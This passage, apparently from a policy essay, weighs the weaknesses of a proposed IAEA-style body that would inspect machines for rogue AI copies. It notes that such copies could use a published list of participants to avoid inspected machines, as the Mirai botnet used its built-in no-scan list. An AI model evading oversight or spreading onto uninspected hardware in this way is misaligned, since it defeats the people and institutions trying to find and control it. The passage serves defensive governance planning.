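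The biggest weakness is that participation would be voluntary unless governments required it by law. Companies with poor security might be the least willing to join. Rogue copies could also use a published list of participants to work out which machines to avoid, much as Mirai used a built-in list of addresses not to scan. The body would have to follow the IAEA's example and make no finding about machines it could not inspect, so its first declarations might cover only a few cloud companies.
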